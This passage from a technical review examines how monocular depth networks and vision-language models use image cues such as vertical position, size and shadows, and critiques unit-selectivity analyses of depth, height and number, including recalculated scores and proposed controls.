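Y is the depth map that N predicts from the whole image, and l_dif measures how much the new map differs from Y in depth, slope and surface orientation. The second term is λ times the average mask value over the n pixels. If λ is 5, lowering that average from 0.4 to 0.3 reduces the second term by 0.5, which lowers the total only if l_dif rises by less than 0.5. Because the target is N's own prediction, the mask shows what N needs to reproduce that prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct.

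Hu and colleagues also tried optimizing a separate mask for each image without G, which gave noisy masks. Searching for the pixels whose removal would do the most damage did not give useful results either.

The accuracy figures are for the ResNet-50 network that You and colleagues later dissected. In the last column, every mask value above 0.025 becomes 1 and the rest become 0, so each pixel is either fully present or absent. The errors are relative to the true depth.

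| λ | Share of pixels kept | RMS error (m), graded mask | RMS error (m), all-or-nothing mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 100% | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| 1 | 92.0% | 0.605 | 0.568 |
| 2 | 74.6% | 0.668 | 0.617 |
| 3 | 58.9% | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| 4 | 42.5% | 0.731 | 0.733 |
| 5 | 36.1% | 0.740 | 0.758 |
| 6 | 21.5% | 0.772 | 0.882 |

Hu and colleagues describe accuracy from sparse pixels as similar to that from the whole image. That fits the 92% row, but at λ = 5, the setting they used for the rest of the study, the error is a third higher with the graded mask. They accept the larger error to get a readable mask. Keeping only the edges in the image gave less accurate depth maps, so the masks contain more than outlines.

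N was not trained on photographs with most of their pixels blanked out, so some of the added error may come from the unfamiliar input rather than from lost information. The table may therefore understate how much the remaining pixels reveal about depth.

The opposite error is also possible. G receives the whole photograph as input, and training rewards it for any mask that makes N reproduce the original depth map, so it could encode depth in the shape of the mask, for example by keeping denser patches of pixels on near surfaces. One could test this by filling all the kept pixels with one plain colour. If N still predicted roughly the right depth map, the depth information would be coming from the mask's shape.

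### Which pixels the masks keep

Indoors, the masks kept some weak edges and dropped some strong ones. In one picture, the mask dropped the strong bottom edge of a cabinet but kept a weaker edge where the cabinet met the wall. In another, it kept the faint lines where a bed met the floor. Hu and colleagues suggest that the network needs these edges to infer the shape of the room. For tables, chairs and other small objects, the masks often kept the whole surface as well as the outline.

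On KITTI, the masks kept a guard rail but not the white line painted on the road, although both have strong edges. They almost always kept the area around the vanishing point, where the parallel edges of the road appear to meet. This could be because the vanishing point reveals the geometry of the scene, or because errors on distant surfaces count more in training.

The masks for four different networks looked much alike. This makes it less likely that the masks depend on a quirk of one network, but the similarity could also come from G, which had the same design each time. However, the masks covered more of the objects' surfaces when the depth network's training loss also penalized errors in the slope of the depth map.

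Hu and colleagues guess from the filled-in objects in the masks that networks recognize things and use their size to judge distance. The masks can't test this because they leave each remaining pixel where it was. A car keeps both its size and its position in the picture, so the depth network could be using either.

### Attribution for one patch

Explaining only a small part of the output avoids the problem of thousands of overlapping maps. Xiong and colleagues did this for their building-height network. They added up the predicted heights in a small square patch, which gave a single number D, and applied a method called integrated gradients to it. The method starts from a black image x′ and brightens it in m equal steps until it becomes the real image x. The attribution of pixel i is approximately

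(x_i − x′_i) · (1/m) · Σ_k ∂D/∂x_i

where the derivative at step k shows how much D would change if pixel i alone became slightly brighter. They used 100 steps. With enough steps, the attributions of all the pixels add up to the difference between D for the real image and D for the black one.

Xiong et al. made an aerial image with four buildings copied from one template at two sizes. Two of the buildings were identical, with a true height of 7.2 m, but the network predicted 10.8 m for the first and 6.9 m for the second. The second building's attribution map covered much more of the surrounding buildings than the first building's did. They conclude that context affects the predicted height.

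The two predictions are stronger evidence for that conclusion than the map. The buildings had the same pixels, so something outside them must have caused the 3.9 m difference. The map suggests that neighbouring buildings helped keep the second prediction close to the true height. Removing those neighbours and predicting the height again would test this.

When the starting image is black, any pixel that is also black in the real image gets zero attribution, however much it matters, because x_i − x′_i = 0. This could hide the effect of shadows, which were important in the experiments with pasted cars.

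### Moving and resizing pasted cars

Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, changed size and position separately to find out which of these visual cues depth networks use. A visual cue is a property of an image from which depth can be inferred. Van Dijk and de Croon considered these two the most useful for judging the distance of cars in KITTI.

If a network knows how tall cars are, it can use Z = fH/h, where H is the car's real height and h its height in the image. Alternatively, it can use the point where the car touches the road. In an early version of the paper, van Dijk and de Croon give the formula for this as

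Z = fY/y

where Y is the height of the camera above the road and y is how far the contact point lies below the centre of the image. The formula assumes flat ground and a level camera. With a focal length of 700 pixels and a camera 1.6 m above the road, a car touching the road 56 pixels below the centre is 700 × 1.6 / 56, or 20 m, away. At 28 pixels it is 40 m away. The published version replaces y with y − y_h, the distance below the horizon, which allows for a slight tilt of the camera.

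In ordinary photographs, a car's size and vertical position agree as cues to depth, because a car farther away is both smaller and closer to the horizon. Van Dijk and de Croon separated the two cues by cutting cars out of KITTI images and pasting them into other scenes in plausible places, such as an empty lane. They increased the simulated distance in steps up to three times the original. In one set of images, both size and position changed with distance. In a second set only position changed, and in a third only size did. They measured the predicted depth on a flat part of the front or rear of the car so that its apparent length wouldn't affect the result.

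The table shows what the formulas imply for a hypothetical car 1.5 m tall when its simulated distance doubles from 20 to 40 m. The last column applies the pattern measured in MonoDepth to the same car.

| What changes | Contact point below horizon | Height in image | Distance from position | Distance from size | MonoDepth's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56 px | 52.5 px | 20 m | 20 m | about 20 m |
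| Position and size | 28 px | 26.25 px | 40 m | 40 m | about 40 m |
| Position only | 28 px | 52.5 px | 40 m | 20 m | slightly over 40 m |
| Size only | 56 px | 26.25 px | 20 m | 40 m | about 20 m |

MonoDepth, a network by Clément Godard and colleagues, followed position and did not respond to size alone. The early version of the paper covers only this network. The published version adds SfMLearner, Semodepth and LKVOLearner, which have different designs and training methods but also did not respond to size alone. LKVOLearner, however, overestimated the distance even when position and size agreed.

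Size had some effect on MonoDepth's estimates, which varied more when only position changed than when position and size changed together. This suggests that an inconsistent size disturbs the estimate. The estimate for the size-only image is also geometrically possible, since a half-size car 20 m away would look the same. But the result shows that these networks don't rely on the typical size of cars.

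### Camera tilt and shadows

A network that uses position in the image to estimate depth must account for where the horizon is, because tilting the camera moves everything in the image up or down. Van Dijk and de Croon inferred MonoDepth's horizon by fitting a line to its depth estimates for the road and extending it to infinite distance. In unaltered KITTI images, the inferred horizon moved by only 0.60 pixels for each pixel the true horizon moved.

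Errors in measuring the true horizon could have flattened that slope, so van Dijk and de Croon repeated the test by cropping the same image at different heights, which shifts the horizon by a known amount. In the early version, they report a slope of 0.71 for this test. This figure is more reliable, but it still means MonoDepth corrected for only part of the tilt. The other three networks also underestimated the shift.

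Suppose the camera tilts up so that the scene moves down by 10 pixels, but the network detects a shift of only 6. The car at 40 m then touches the road 38 pixels below the centre. Subtracting 6 instead of 10 leaves 32 pixels, and the formula gives 35 m. For the car at 20 m, it gives 18.7 m. The same tilt therefore causes a larger percentage error for the car farther away. MonoDepth may not compute this formula exactly, but its distance estimates for cars did change when the images were cropped.

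Other tests examined how MonoDepth finds an object. A fridge and a dog pasted onto the road didn't show up in the depth map until van Dijk and de Croon added a black shadow underneath. Across 60 backgrounds, a black strip at least 13 pixels thick along the bottom of a shape was enough to bring its average depth error below 10%, relative to the estimate for a realistic shape. A white strip did not work, even with similar contrast to the road. Colour mattered little, since accuracy (δ1.25) fell only from 0.841 to 0.831 on greyscale images. It fell to 0.691 when each object had the flat average colour of its class.

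### Do newer depth networks use the same cues?

*How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* (Mortimer and Wünsche, 2023) repeats some of these tests on DPT, a depth network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. DPT depended less on the contact point than MonoDepth did, and it detected the fridge without a shadow. It didn't respond to size alone either. DPT was also trained on much more varied data, so the improvement may not come from the transformer layers.

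*Towards Explainability in Monocular Depth Estimation* (Arampatzakis, Pavlidis and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason not to generalize from KITTI. The study tested three families of networks on 23,800 images of black cylinders on a white background, where relative size was the only cue. Average accuracy was about 77%. DenseDepth did well when trained on NYU Depth V2, but the same design trained on KITTI was among the worst. This fits the results with pasted cars, because KITTI's camera is always at the same height above a fairly flat road. An object's position in the image therefore reliably indicates its distance, and a network can rely less on size.

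The 77% figure is hard to interpret on its own because Arampatzakis and colleagues rescaled each prediction and added a constant before scoring it. Their example image contains two objects, and these two adjustments can make any two different predicted depths match the true ones. The comparison between training sets is more informative because they adjusted every network's predictions in the same way.

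More recent work confirms that depth networks depend on pictorial cues but is less specific about which ones. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025) reports that illusions of depth consistently misled current networks.

Ul Abidin, Dimas and Iakovidis (2026), in *Self-Supervised Perceptually Interpretable Monocular Depth Estimation*, built a network that processes red-green contrast, blue-yellow contrast, fine texture and lightness in separate branches. Each branch predicts its own map of inverse depth (one divided by depth), and the output is a fixed weighted sum of the four maps. Removing a branch and subtracting the new output from the old shows that branch's contribution at every pixel.

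On KITTI, networks with only one of these inputs had a δ1.25 between 0.828 and 0.854, compared with 0.857 for all four. No single component was essential. However, all four can show where a car meets the road, so every branch may be using the same position cue. Ul Abidin and colleagues note that their components aren't complete geometric cues.

### Conflicting cues in vision-language models

Most recent cue experiments concern vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) sorted questions about which of two objects is farther away by whether the farther one is also higher in the picture. In EmbSpatial-Bench, a set of questions about photographs, the farther object was higher in 80.9% of the depth questions and clearly not higher in only 10.7%. A model can therefore score well by treating "higher" as "farther".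 Qwen3-VL-235B correctly answered 73.3% of the questions where the farther object was higher and 41.7% of those where it clearly wasn't.

Ordinary photographs contain other cues that could explain part of this gap. Min and colleagues therefore rendered scenes inside a tunnel, where objects can be attached to the floor, walls or ceiling, so an object can move up or down in the image while staying at the same depth. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.776 when the farther object was higher and 0.360 when it was lower. Training on more spatial questions had mixed effects. With 2 million examples, one model's gap on another benchmark shrank from 34.4 to 3.4 percentage points, while Qwen2.5-VL's gap on EmbSpatial-Bench grew from 22.1 to 36.9.

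Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, varied size as well as vertical position, in eleven models. Each rendered scene contained two objects, and the model had to name the closer one. In some scenes both cues favoured the right answer, and in others one cue favoured the wrong answer while the other was neutral. The results for two models show how much this could matter:

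| Model | Both cues right | Size misleading | Position misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.4% | 50.2% | 42.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 98.6% | 42.0% | 7.4% |

Misleading position reduced accuracy more than misleading size did in eight of the eleven models. The effect was smaller in real photographs. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 75.0% of questions correctly when position was misleading, compared with 89.2% when both cues were right. Unlike the depth networks trained on KITTI, these models also relied on size.

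Zou and Marttinen then averaged the models' activations at each object's location, subtracted one average from the other, and trained a probe to predict from the difference which object was closer. For the rendered scenes with misleading positions, the probe was right 99.0% of the time on Qwen3-VL-8B, while the model's own answers were right only 42.8% of the time. On photographs, replacing the image with plain grey reduced the probe's accuracy from 82.6% to 40.3%, so the probe depended on the picture and not just on where the objects were.

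To test whether this depth information could affect the answer, they strengthened it by pushing the two objects' activations in opposite directions, based on the probe's prediction. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 42.8% to 71.4% when the objects' positions were misleading, while random directions had almost no effect. On photographs, its accuracy rose only from 75.0% to 80.6%, and two Gemma models became less accurate. A model can therefore contain the correct depth order and still give the wrong answer, but getting it to use that information is much harder in some designs than in others.

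Newer commercial models make similar mistakes. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash on statements such as "this cube fits between those two objects". For half of the statements, a simple measurement of the picture would give the wrong answer. With little reasoning, the models' accuracy was 18 to 37 percentage points lower on that half. Some of these harder statements also involved hidden or borderline contacts, and the gap was 7 to 29 points when those types were excluded. Given coordinates on the ground and a definition of each relation, the same models were right 99 to 100% of the time, so they could reason about the layout but didn't reliably recover it from the picture.

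### One pasted car, three methods

If we move the invented car, which is 20 m away, up the image without shrinking it until it touches the road 28 pixels below the horizon, the predicted distance rises to about 40 m. Nobody appears to have tested such a car with all three kinds of analysis, but existing results suggest what each would show.

An attribution map for a patch on the rear of the car would probably highlight the car's outline. MonoDepth still detected a car when van Dijk and de Croon erased its inside, but not when they erased its sides or bottom edge. The dark strip under the car should also stand out, unless the method uses a black image as its baseline. After the car is moved, the map would highlight much the same parts of it in their new place. The map would show where the evidence is, but not that moving it changes the estimated distance.

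The cue test compares two images that differ in one property, so it shows whether that property affects the network's depth estimate. The result can also be used to predict estimates for untested cars and camera angles. But the test doesn't show how the network gets from the point where the car meets the ground to a depth.

Unit analysis starts with the units inside the network. Suppose a late layer has 64 units with assigned ranges, one for each space-increasing bin between 1 and 80 m. Before the move, unit 43, whose range is about 19 to 20 m, should be active on the car. Afterwards, unit 53, whose range is about 38 to 40 m, should be active there instead. This would show how the layer represents the depth estimate, though a unit that merely detects position in the picture could behave the same way.

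| Method | What it can show about the car | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | The outline and the strip below it affect the depth | Whether their size or their position matters |
| Cue test | Position changes the depth, but size alone doesn't | How the network turns position into depth |
| Unit analysis | Activity moves from unit 43 to unit 53 | Which property of the image caused the change |

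### The black-box dispute

You et al. object that the studies of pixels and cues "still treat the networks as black boxes" and so reveal little about internal representations. The black-box description is accurate. Van Dijk and de Croon say they treat the network as a black box, and they compare their approach to experiments on human vision. Hu, Zhang and Okatani send gradients through the depth network to train G, but they don't examine the depth network's hidden layers.

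Van Dijk and de Croon worked this way because, they write, a collection of features to which a network is sensitive is "not a full explanation of its behavior". The early version leaves out "full", which makes the claim stronger. They were writing about feature visualization and attribution, two years before the work on depth-selective units, but the point also applies to response curves. A car maker could learn from the cropping experiment that mounting the camera at a different angle will cause errors, but not from a list of 128 units and their preferred depths.

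The results from vision-language models, on the other hand, support analyzing internal activations as well as answers. The probe shows that Qwen3-VL-8B usually has the information needed to tell which object is closer when position is misleading, which one might not conclude from its answers alone. Changing how the model uses depth is therefore a more promising remedy than teaching it to perceive depth.

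Such a mismatch is probably smaller in the last layers of depth networks, because the refining module computes the depth map directly from layers D and MFF. It could be larger in earlier layers. Response curves from ordinary road photographs can't separate position from depth, but recording unit activations while moving and resizing pasted cars would show where in the network position starts to determine depth. This would take little more work than the original experiment.

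## Separating depth from the things that vary with it

Many things besides depth change from the near parts of a photograph to the far parts. Far surfaces usually lie closer to the horizon, their texture looks finer, and they often belong to different kinds of objects. Brightness can change too, for example when a window lights one end of a room. A unit that responds to any of these properties can have a peaked response curve for depth, because its average response in each depth bin also reflects whatever else the pixels at that depth have in common.

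Depth is strongly linked to some other properties, such as an object's vertical position in the image. In the photographs that Zou and Marttinen used, the lower of two objects was closer in 76.3% of the pairs that differed clearly in vertical position. The larger object was closer in only 58.1% of the pairs that differed clearly in size.

### A unit that responds to one strip of the image

Suppose a camera with a focal length of 720 pixels sits 1.65 m above a flat road. A hypothetical unit is active only in the image rows 45 to 55 pixels below the horizon, regardless of what appears there. By the flat-ground formula from the cue experiments, the road is 720 × 1.65 / 55 = 21.6 m away at the bottom of this strip and 720 × 1.65 / 45 = 26.4 m away at the top. The unit's response curve therefore peaks at depths of roughly 22 to 26 m, although the unit responds only to position in the image.

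If the images contained only road, the unit would be active in about three of 64 space-increasing bins between 1 and 80 m, which gives a very high depth selectivity of about 0.94. Other objects would lower the score. For example, a car 1.5 m tall and 15 m away covers the rows from 7 to 79 pixels below the horizon, so it crosses the strip and adds activity at 15 m. But the unit's peak activity would stay at 22 to 26 m as long as most of the strip showed road.

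A convolutional unit can respond to one strip of the image, even though it applies the same weights everywhere, because most networks add a border of zeros around each layer's input. Filters near the edge therefore receive different values from filters in the middle, and later layers can carry that difference inwards. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) found a surprising amount of information about absolute position in commonly used networks.

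*Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) reports that a small model could learn to output a map of image positions from a trained network's activations, but could hardly do so from the image alone. Deeper layers contained more position information than earlier ones. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) traces this information to individual units. It finds units sensitive to left and right by comparing each unit's activation for an image and for its mirror image. This makes units for particular rows plausible but doesn't show that they exist.

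### Height and object class in aerial images

Object type can mislead in the same way. The best evidence comes from Xiong and colleagues, who measured how the same units respond to both object type and height, in networks that predict height above the ground from aerial images. They point out that an object's height, unlike its depth, doesn't depend on where the camera is. Cars can be at any distance from a camera but are all about the same height, so height is probably harder to separate from object type than depth is.

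For each unit k, they averaged the activation over the pixels of each class (CR) and over the pixels in each range of height (HR), in the same way as for depth. The class selectivity and height selectivity are then

CS_k = |CR_max − CR_rest| / |CR_max + CR_rest|

HS_k = |HR_max − HR_rest| / |HR_max + HR_rest|

where "rest" means the average over all the other classes or height ranges. These match the depth score as long as no average is negative. With a largest average of 1 and a mean of −0.5 for the others, the result would be 3, although Xiong et al. give the range as 0 to 1.

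Some units were selective for ranges of height and others for classes, even though training used only height labels. Xiong et al. list four units from a Swin Transformer and four from a U-Net, a convolutional network. The last column below gives each score as recalculated from the four responses beside it.

| Network | Unit | Ground | High vegetation | Building | Water | Published score | Recalculated |
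|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 87 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Swin | 20 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Swin | 255 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Swin | 371 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| U-Net | 17 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| U-Net | 29 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| U-Net | 14 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
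| U-Net | 16 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.33 |

Xiong et al. conclude that the transformer has significantly stronger class selectivity. The table supports this for vegetation and buildings but not for ground, where the U-Net's units score about as high. The published scores also don't match the scores recalculated from the published responses. By the recalculated scores, the most selective of the eight units is in the U-Net. The responses are normalized, which could explain the mismatch if the normalization did more than divide each unit's responses by a constant.

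Four units are also a small share of the 512 in the Swin network's last layer. If each unit's averages for the four classes were random numbers, as in the baseline for depth selectivity, about one unit in 162, or about three of the 512, would score above 0.8. A few high scores are therefore weak evidence, and the scores of all 512 units would be much more useful.

The segmentation results are better evidence for the comparison. Xiong et al. trained versions of the Swin network and the U-Net with only 16 units in the last layer, turned their activation maps into building and tree masks, and scored the masks with the same overlap measure as *Network Dissection*. On the real images of the DFC 2019 dataset, the Swin network scored 0.269 for buildings and 0.348 for trees, while the U-Net scored 0.092 and 0.077.

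### Tall things and buildings

Unit 20 may look like a building detector because buildings are tall, and a unit that seems selective for large heights may actually be a building detector. The table shows an invented unit for each case, and the two have identical height curves.

| Height above ground | Share of pixels on buildings | Both units, all pixels | Building detector, buildings only | Height unit, buildings only |
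|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 m | 2% | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 3–10 m | 40% | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 10–30 m | 90% | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |

The building detector outputs 1 on every building and 0 elsewhere, while the height unit's activation depends only on height. Both have a height selectivity of 0.62 over all pixels. Over building pixels alone, the detector's selectivity falls to 0 and the height unit's stays at 0.62.

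Height selectivity within one class would therefore settle which of the two a unit is. Computing it only requires multiplying the two masks:

R_k^(c,h) = Σ_i S(F_k(x_i) ⊙ M_i^c ⊙ M_i^h) / Σ_i S(M_i^c ⊙ M_i^h)

F_k(x_i) is the unit's enlarged activation map for image i, and M_i^c and M_i^h are the masks for class c and height range h.

Xiong and colleagues don't report this, although they had the necessary data. The 2,786 images in DFC 2019 and the 2,159 in their own Washington DC dataset have both height and class labels.

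The published responses allow one rough check with height fixed and class varying. Ground and water are both at a height of about zero, so a unit that responds only to height should respond to them equally. Unit 255 responds 5.6 times as strongly to ground as to water, and the U-Net's Unit 17 about 26 times as strongly. These units must therefore respond to something about the appearance of ground besides its height.

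Xiong et al. found no clearly selective units for water or elevated roads, which they attribute to the lack of a clear height difference from the ground. This suggests that the network learns to recognize classes mainly where doing so helps it predict height. If so, the question of whether a unit represents "building" or "tall" may have no clear answer in ordinary images, because training never required the network to separate the two.

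Size would still be a confound within a class, since taller buildings often cover more ground. When Xiong et al. pasted a building template into images at five sizes, from 0.3 to 3 times its original area, the predicted height generally rose with size. A fair comparison among buildings would therefore also match their area.

### The pasted cow and bottle

Xiong et al. also pasted a cow, a bottle and a tree into an aerial image. The cow and the bottle stood out in almost all the activation maps, while the tree stood out only in the maps of tree-selective units. The tree serves as a control, showing that pasting alone doesn't activate every unit.

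They used this to detect unfamiliar objects. At each pixel, they divided each unit's activation by the total across all units, then subtracted the variance of these shares from 1. If four units each have an activation of 1, each share is 0.25, so the variance is 0 and the score is 1. If the activations are 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the variance is about 0.15 and the score is about 0.85. An object that activates all the units about equally therefore gets a high score.

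The cow activates units in almost every map, even though the network predicts only one height for each pixel. If each unit simply signalled its own range of heights, only the units for the predicted height would be active there. The units' labels, whether heights or classes, therefore don't hold for unfamiliar objects. But Xiong et al. show only example images, so it's hard to say how often this happens.

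### Matching and regression

The within-class comparison is a form of matching, which also works for properties other than class. To control for image row, one would compare pixels in the same row at different depths. In the strip below the horizon, the road is about 24 m away and the side of a car might be 15 m away. The invented strip unit would respond equally to both, but a depth unit tuned to 24 m would respond only to the road. One can match texture by measuring how much neighbouring pixels differ, and brightness by taking a local average.

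Matching quickly runs short of data because many combinations of row and depth don't exist. On flat ground, for example, the road never appears at 60 m in a row where it is normally at 24 m. With 64 depth bins, 20 groups of rows and ten classes, there are 12,800 combinations, most of which contain few or no images.

Regression uses all the pixels at once. One fits a model that predicts the unit's activation from row, class, texture and brightness, then adds the depth bin and checks how much the prediction improves on scenes left out of the fit. Suppose row alone explains 40% of the variation in a unit's activation, depth alone explains 42%, and both together explain 43%. Depth then adds 3 percentage points to what row explains, and row adds 1 to what depth explains. No statistical adjustment can determine how much of the other 39 points is due to row and how much to depth.

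A model that separates the effect of depth from that of image row should treat row as a categorical variable rather than a linear one. Road depth is inversely proportional to the distance below the horizon in the image, so a linear term for row would leave a curved residual that looks like an effect of depth.

A sensible test of a depth unit is whether it responds to the same depth when different cues indicate it. Controlling for every cue at once would go too far. A network can only estimate depth from properties of the image, so the response of even a perfect depth unit will vary with those properties.

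### Rendered scenes

Rendering can supply the combinations of depth, apparent size and vertical position that photographs lack. Zou and Marttinen chose these three values independently for each object in their rendered scenes, then worked out the physical size and location that would produce them. Depths ran from 2.5 to 7 m. To match two objects in size or vertical position, they rendered a scene up to four times, until the objects' areas differed by at most 3% or their centres by at most one pixel row.

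The scenes kept lighting, fog, a checkerboard floor and walls as other valid cues to depth. If nothing in the picture changed with depth, no network could detect the change, so a render can separate depth from chosen cues but not from all of them.

One could test a unit by plotting its response curve on such computer-generated scenes and comparing the peak with the one from photographs. The peak could also be missing because the network doesn't work on computer graphics, so its predicted depths need to be checked first.

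### Shifted crops and other cameras

Shifting an image vertically separates row from depth without the need to render new images. Van Dijk and de Croon took seven crops of each image, shifted up or down by up to 30 pixels, but measured only the predicted depth. Recording unit activations on the same crops would show which quantity each unit responds to. The table gives the preferred range of the invented unit and of three alternatives that are indistinguishable in the original images.

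| What the unit follows | Original images | Scene moved down by 20 pixels | Camera raised to 2.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed image rows | 22–26 m | 34–48 m | 33–40 m |
| Distance below the visible horizon | 22–26 m | 22–26 m | 33–40 m |
| True depth | 22–26 m | 22–26 m | 22–26 m |
| MonoDepth's estimate | 22–26 m | 24–30 m | 33–40 m |

The last row assumes that MonoDepth registers 71% of the shift, as it did in the cropping experiment, and estimates depth as if the camera were at its training height. If so, raising the camera would make the unit's response inaccurate only because it makes the whole network's depth estimates inaccurate. Plotting the unit's activity against both predicted and true depth would show this.

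Tilted crops, which van Dijk and de Croon also used, put several depths into one row. With a roll of 3°, the horizon is about 16 pixels higher at 300 pixels to one side of the centre and 16 pixels lower at 300 pixels to the other. At those two points, a row 50 pixels below the horizon at the centre shows flat ground at about 18 m and 35 m, respectively. A unit that responds to the row rather than to depth would respond along all of it.

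Testing on a second dataset changes several things at once, including the camera, the objects and the lighting. If a unit keeps its preferred depth, that rules out many alternative explanations, but if the preference changes, the cause is unclear. The network also has to work on both datasets, so two road datasets with different cameras would suit this test better than one dataset of roads and one of living rooms.

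### What the 2021 and 2022 papers left out

You et al. don't report a control for image row, object class, texture or brightness. They used indoor and road scenes, but trained and scored a separate network on each, so the results don't show whether any unit responds to the same range of depths with a new camera. They leave semantics, surface orientation and the boundaries where one object hides another to future work.

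Xiong et al. added class labels and altered images but did not make the comparisons that would combine the two. When they changed the class or size of an object, they measured the predicted height but not the units' responses. They also do not report adjusting for texture or brightness, or testing whether a unit keeps its preferred height on a second dataset.

### Controls in newer work on features

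Most recent well-controlled studies examine directions in a layer (weighted combinations of many units) rather than single units. A probe may succeed without using the image. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, tested vision-language models with and without the image. Left-right judgments fell to chance without it, while vertical judgments did not depend on it. Depth judgments did depend on the image but were systematically reversed on one benchmark's front-back questions. The researchers conclude that probing and steering overstate how much models draw on the image, because neither method checks whether the signal depends on it.

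This control could easily be adapted to units by pairing each activation map with the depth map of a different road photograph and recomputing the response curve. The strip unit would keep nearly all of its peak, because its rows show road at about the same depth in most images. A true depth unit would keep some of its peak for the same reason, so only the drop from the correct pairing to the wrong one reflects the depth in each particular image.

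Zou and Marttinen trained their probe on rendered scenes in which neither size nor vertical position predicted which object was closer. They also used photographs to check whether the probe had merely learned that some categories are usually closer than others, such as cups and sofas. It was right 84.4% of the time for pairs of categories that never occurred together in its training data, compared with 84.5% overall, so object category can't explain much of its accuracy.

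Min and colleagues measured how much the directions for depth and vertical position overlap. They asked a vision-language model about two objects, swapped the objects in the question and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Averaging these differences gave one direction each for "above", "below", "far" and "close". Their index is

¼ [cos(above, far) + cos(below, close) − cos(above, close) − cos(below, far)]

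where cos is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. An index of zero means that depth and vertical position are independent. All 16 models in their comparison had positive values, from 0.279 to 0.606. Training on 2 million spatial examples raised one model's index from 0.279 to 0.474, so more data of this kind can make the overlap worse.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing individual features. For *Into the Rabbit Hull*, they studied DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, using a sparse autoencoder, which expresses a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Theirs had 32,000 features, with about eight active at each location. They ranked the features by how much each contributed to a linear prediction of depth and examined the top 100.

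Fel et al. then altered the images to remove some cues and keep others, for example by blurring away shadows or by smoothing surfaces while keeping outlines. The features fell into three main groups, which responded to perspective lines, to shadows and soft lighting, and to sudden changes in fine texture, though some features responded to a mixture. They don't plot activity against depth, so a feature in the shadow group may or may not have a preferred distance. But the grouping suggests that much of the information DINOv2 gives a depth predictor is about separate cues rather than distance itself.

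They also found three features that were active across the whole dataset and indicated only whether a location was on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. The "bottom" feature is a real counterpart of the invented strip unit. In most photographs taken at eye level, its response curve would peak at near depths.

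## Units tuned to number and to curve orientation

Number and curve orientation are easier to isolate than depth, which in a photograph always comes with a position, a texture and a kind of object. An experimenter can draw exactly eight dots, or a curve turned by exactly 30°, and then change one property at a time. The best-known experiments on both quantities used networks trained only to name the objects in photographs, so a unit that prefers eight dots was not trained to do so.

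### Dots that differ in number and little else

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained a convolutional network on about 1.2 million photographs from 1,000 categories. The network classified 49.9% of new photographs correctly. They then removed the part that outputs categories, presented the remaining network with images of 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 30 dots, and recorded the activations of its last layer.

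That layer has 768 channels, each with an activation map of 7 by 7 values. Nasr and colleagues count each value as a separate unit, for a total of 37,632. The depth studies count a whole channel as one unit, so the percentages for number and for depth aren't directly comparable.

A display with more dots usually has more dark area too, and the dots cover more of the picture. Since no single set of images can hold all such properties constant, Nasr et al. used three:

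| Stimulus set | What stays about the same | What can still change with number |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Dot radius, about 7 pixels | Total area and density |
| Area and density | Total area, 1,200 pixels, and the average distance between dots | Dot size |
| Shape and spread | The outer boundary around all the items, for more than four items | Density; the items also vary in shape |

The response of a unit that detects dark area would rise with number in the standard set and stay flat in the second set. A unit that responds to small dots would stay flat in the standard set but seem to prefer large numbers in the second, where the radius falls from about 19.5 pixels for a single dot to about 3.6 for each of 30 dots.

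These sets don't hold the total length of the dots' outlines constant. The length grows from about 44 pixels for one dot to about 1,320 for 30 in the standard set, and from about 123 to about 673 in the second set. The activation of a unit that responds to edges would therefore rise with the number of dots in both.

### Selecting units by analysis of variance

Nasr and colleagues drew seven images for each number in each stimulus set, or 336 in total. For each unit, they ran an analysis of variance with number and stimulus set as factors. The analysis also tested for an interaction between the two, which would mean that the curve of the unit's response against number changes shape from set to set.

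They called a unit number-selective if the effect of number was significant (p < 0.01) while the effects of stimulus set and interaction were not. 3,601 units, or 9.6% of the layer, met this criterion. If activations were unrelated to the images, about 1% of units, or 370, would pass by chance, so chance does not explain most of the units that passed.

The weak point is requiring two effects to be absent. A non-significant result can mean that the stimulus set makes no difference, or that seven images per condition are too few to detect a difference.

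### The shape of the number curves

A unit's preferred number is the number of dots that produces its highest average response. Preferences covered the whole range, but most were for small numbers. Of the 3,601 units, 1,110 preferred one dot and 78% preferred six or fewer, while only 19 preferred 22. Recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys also show more neurons that prefer small numbers than large ones.

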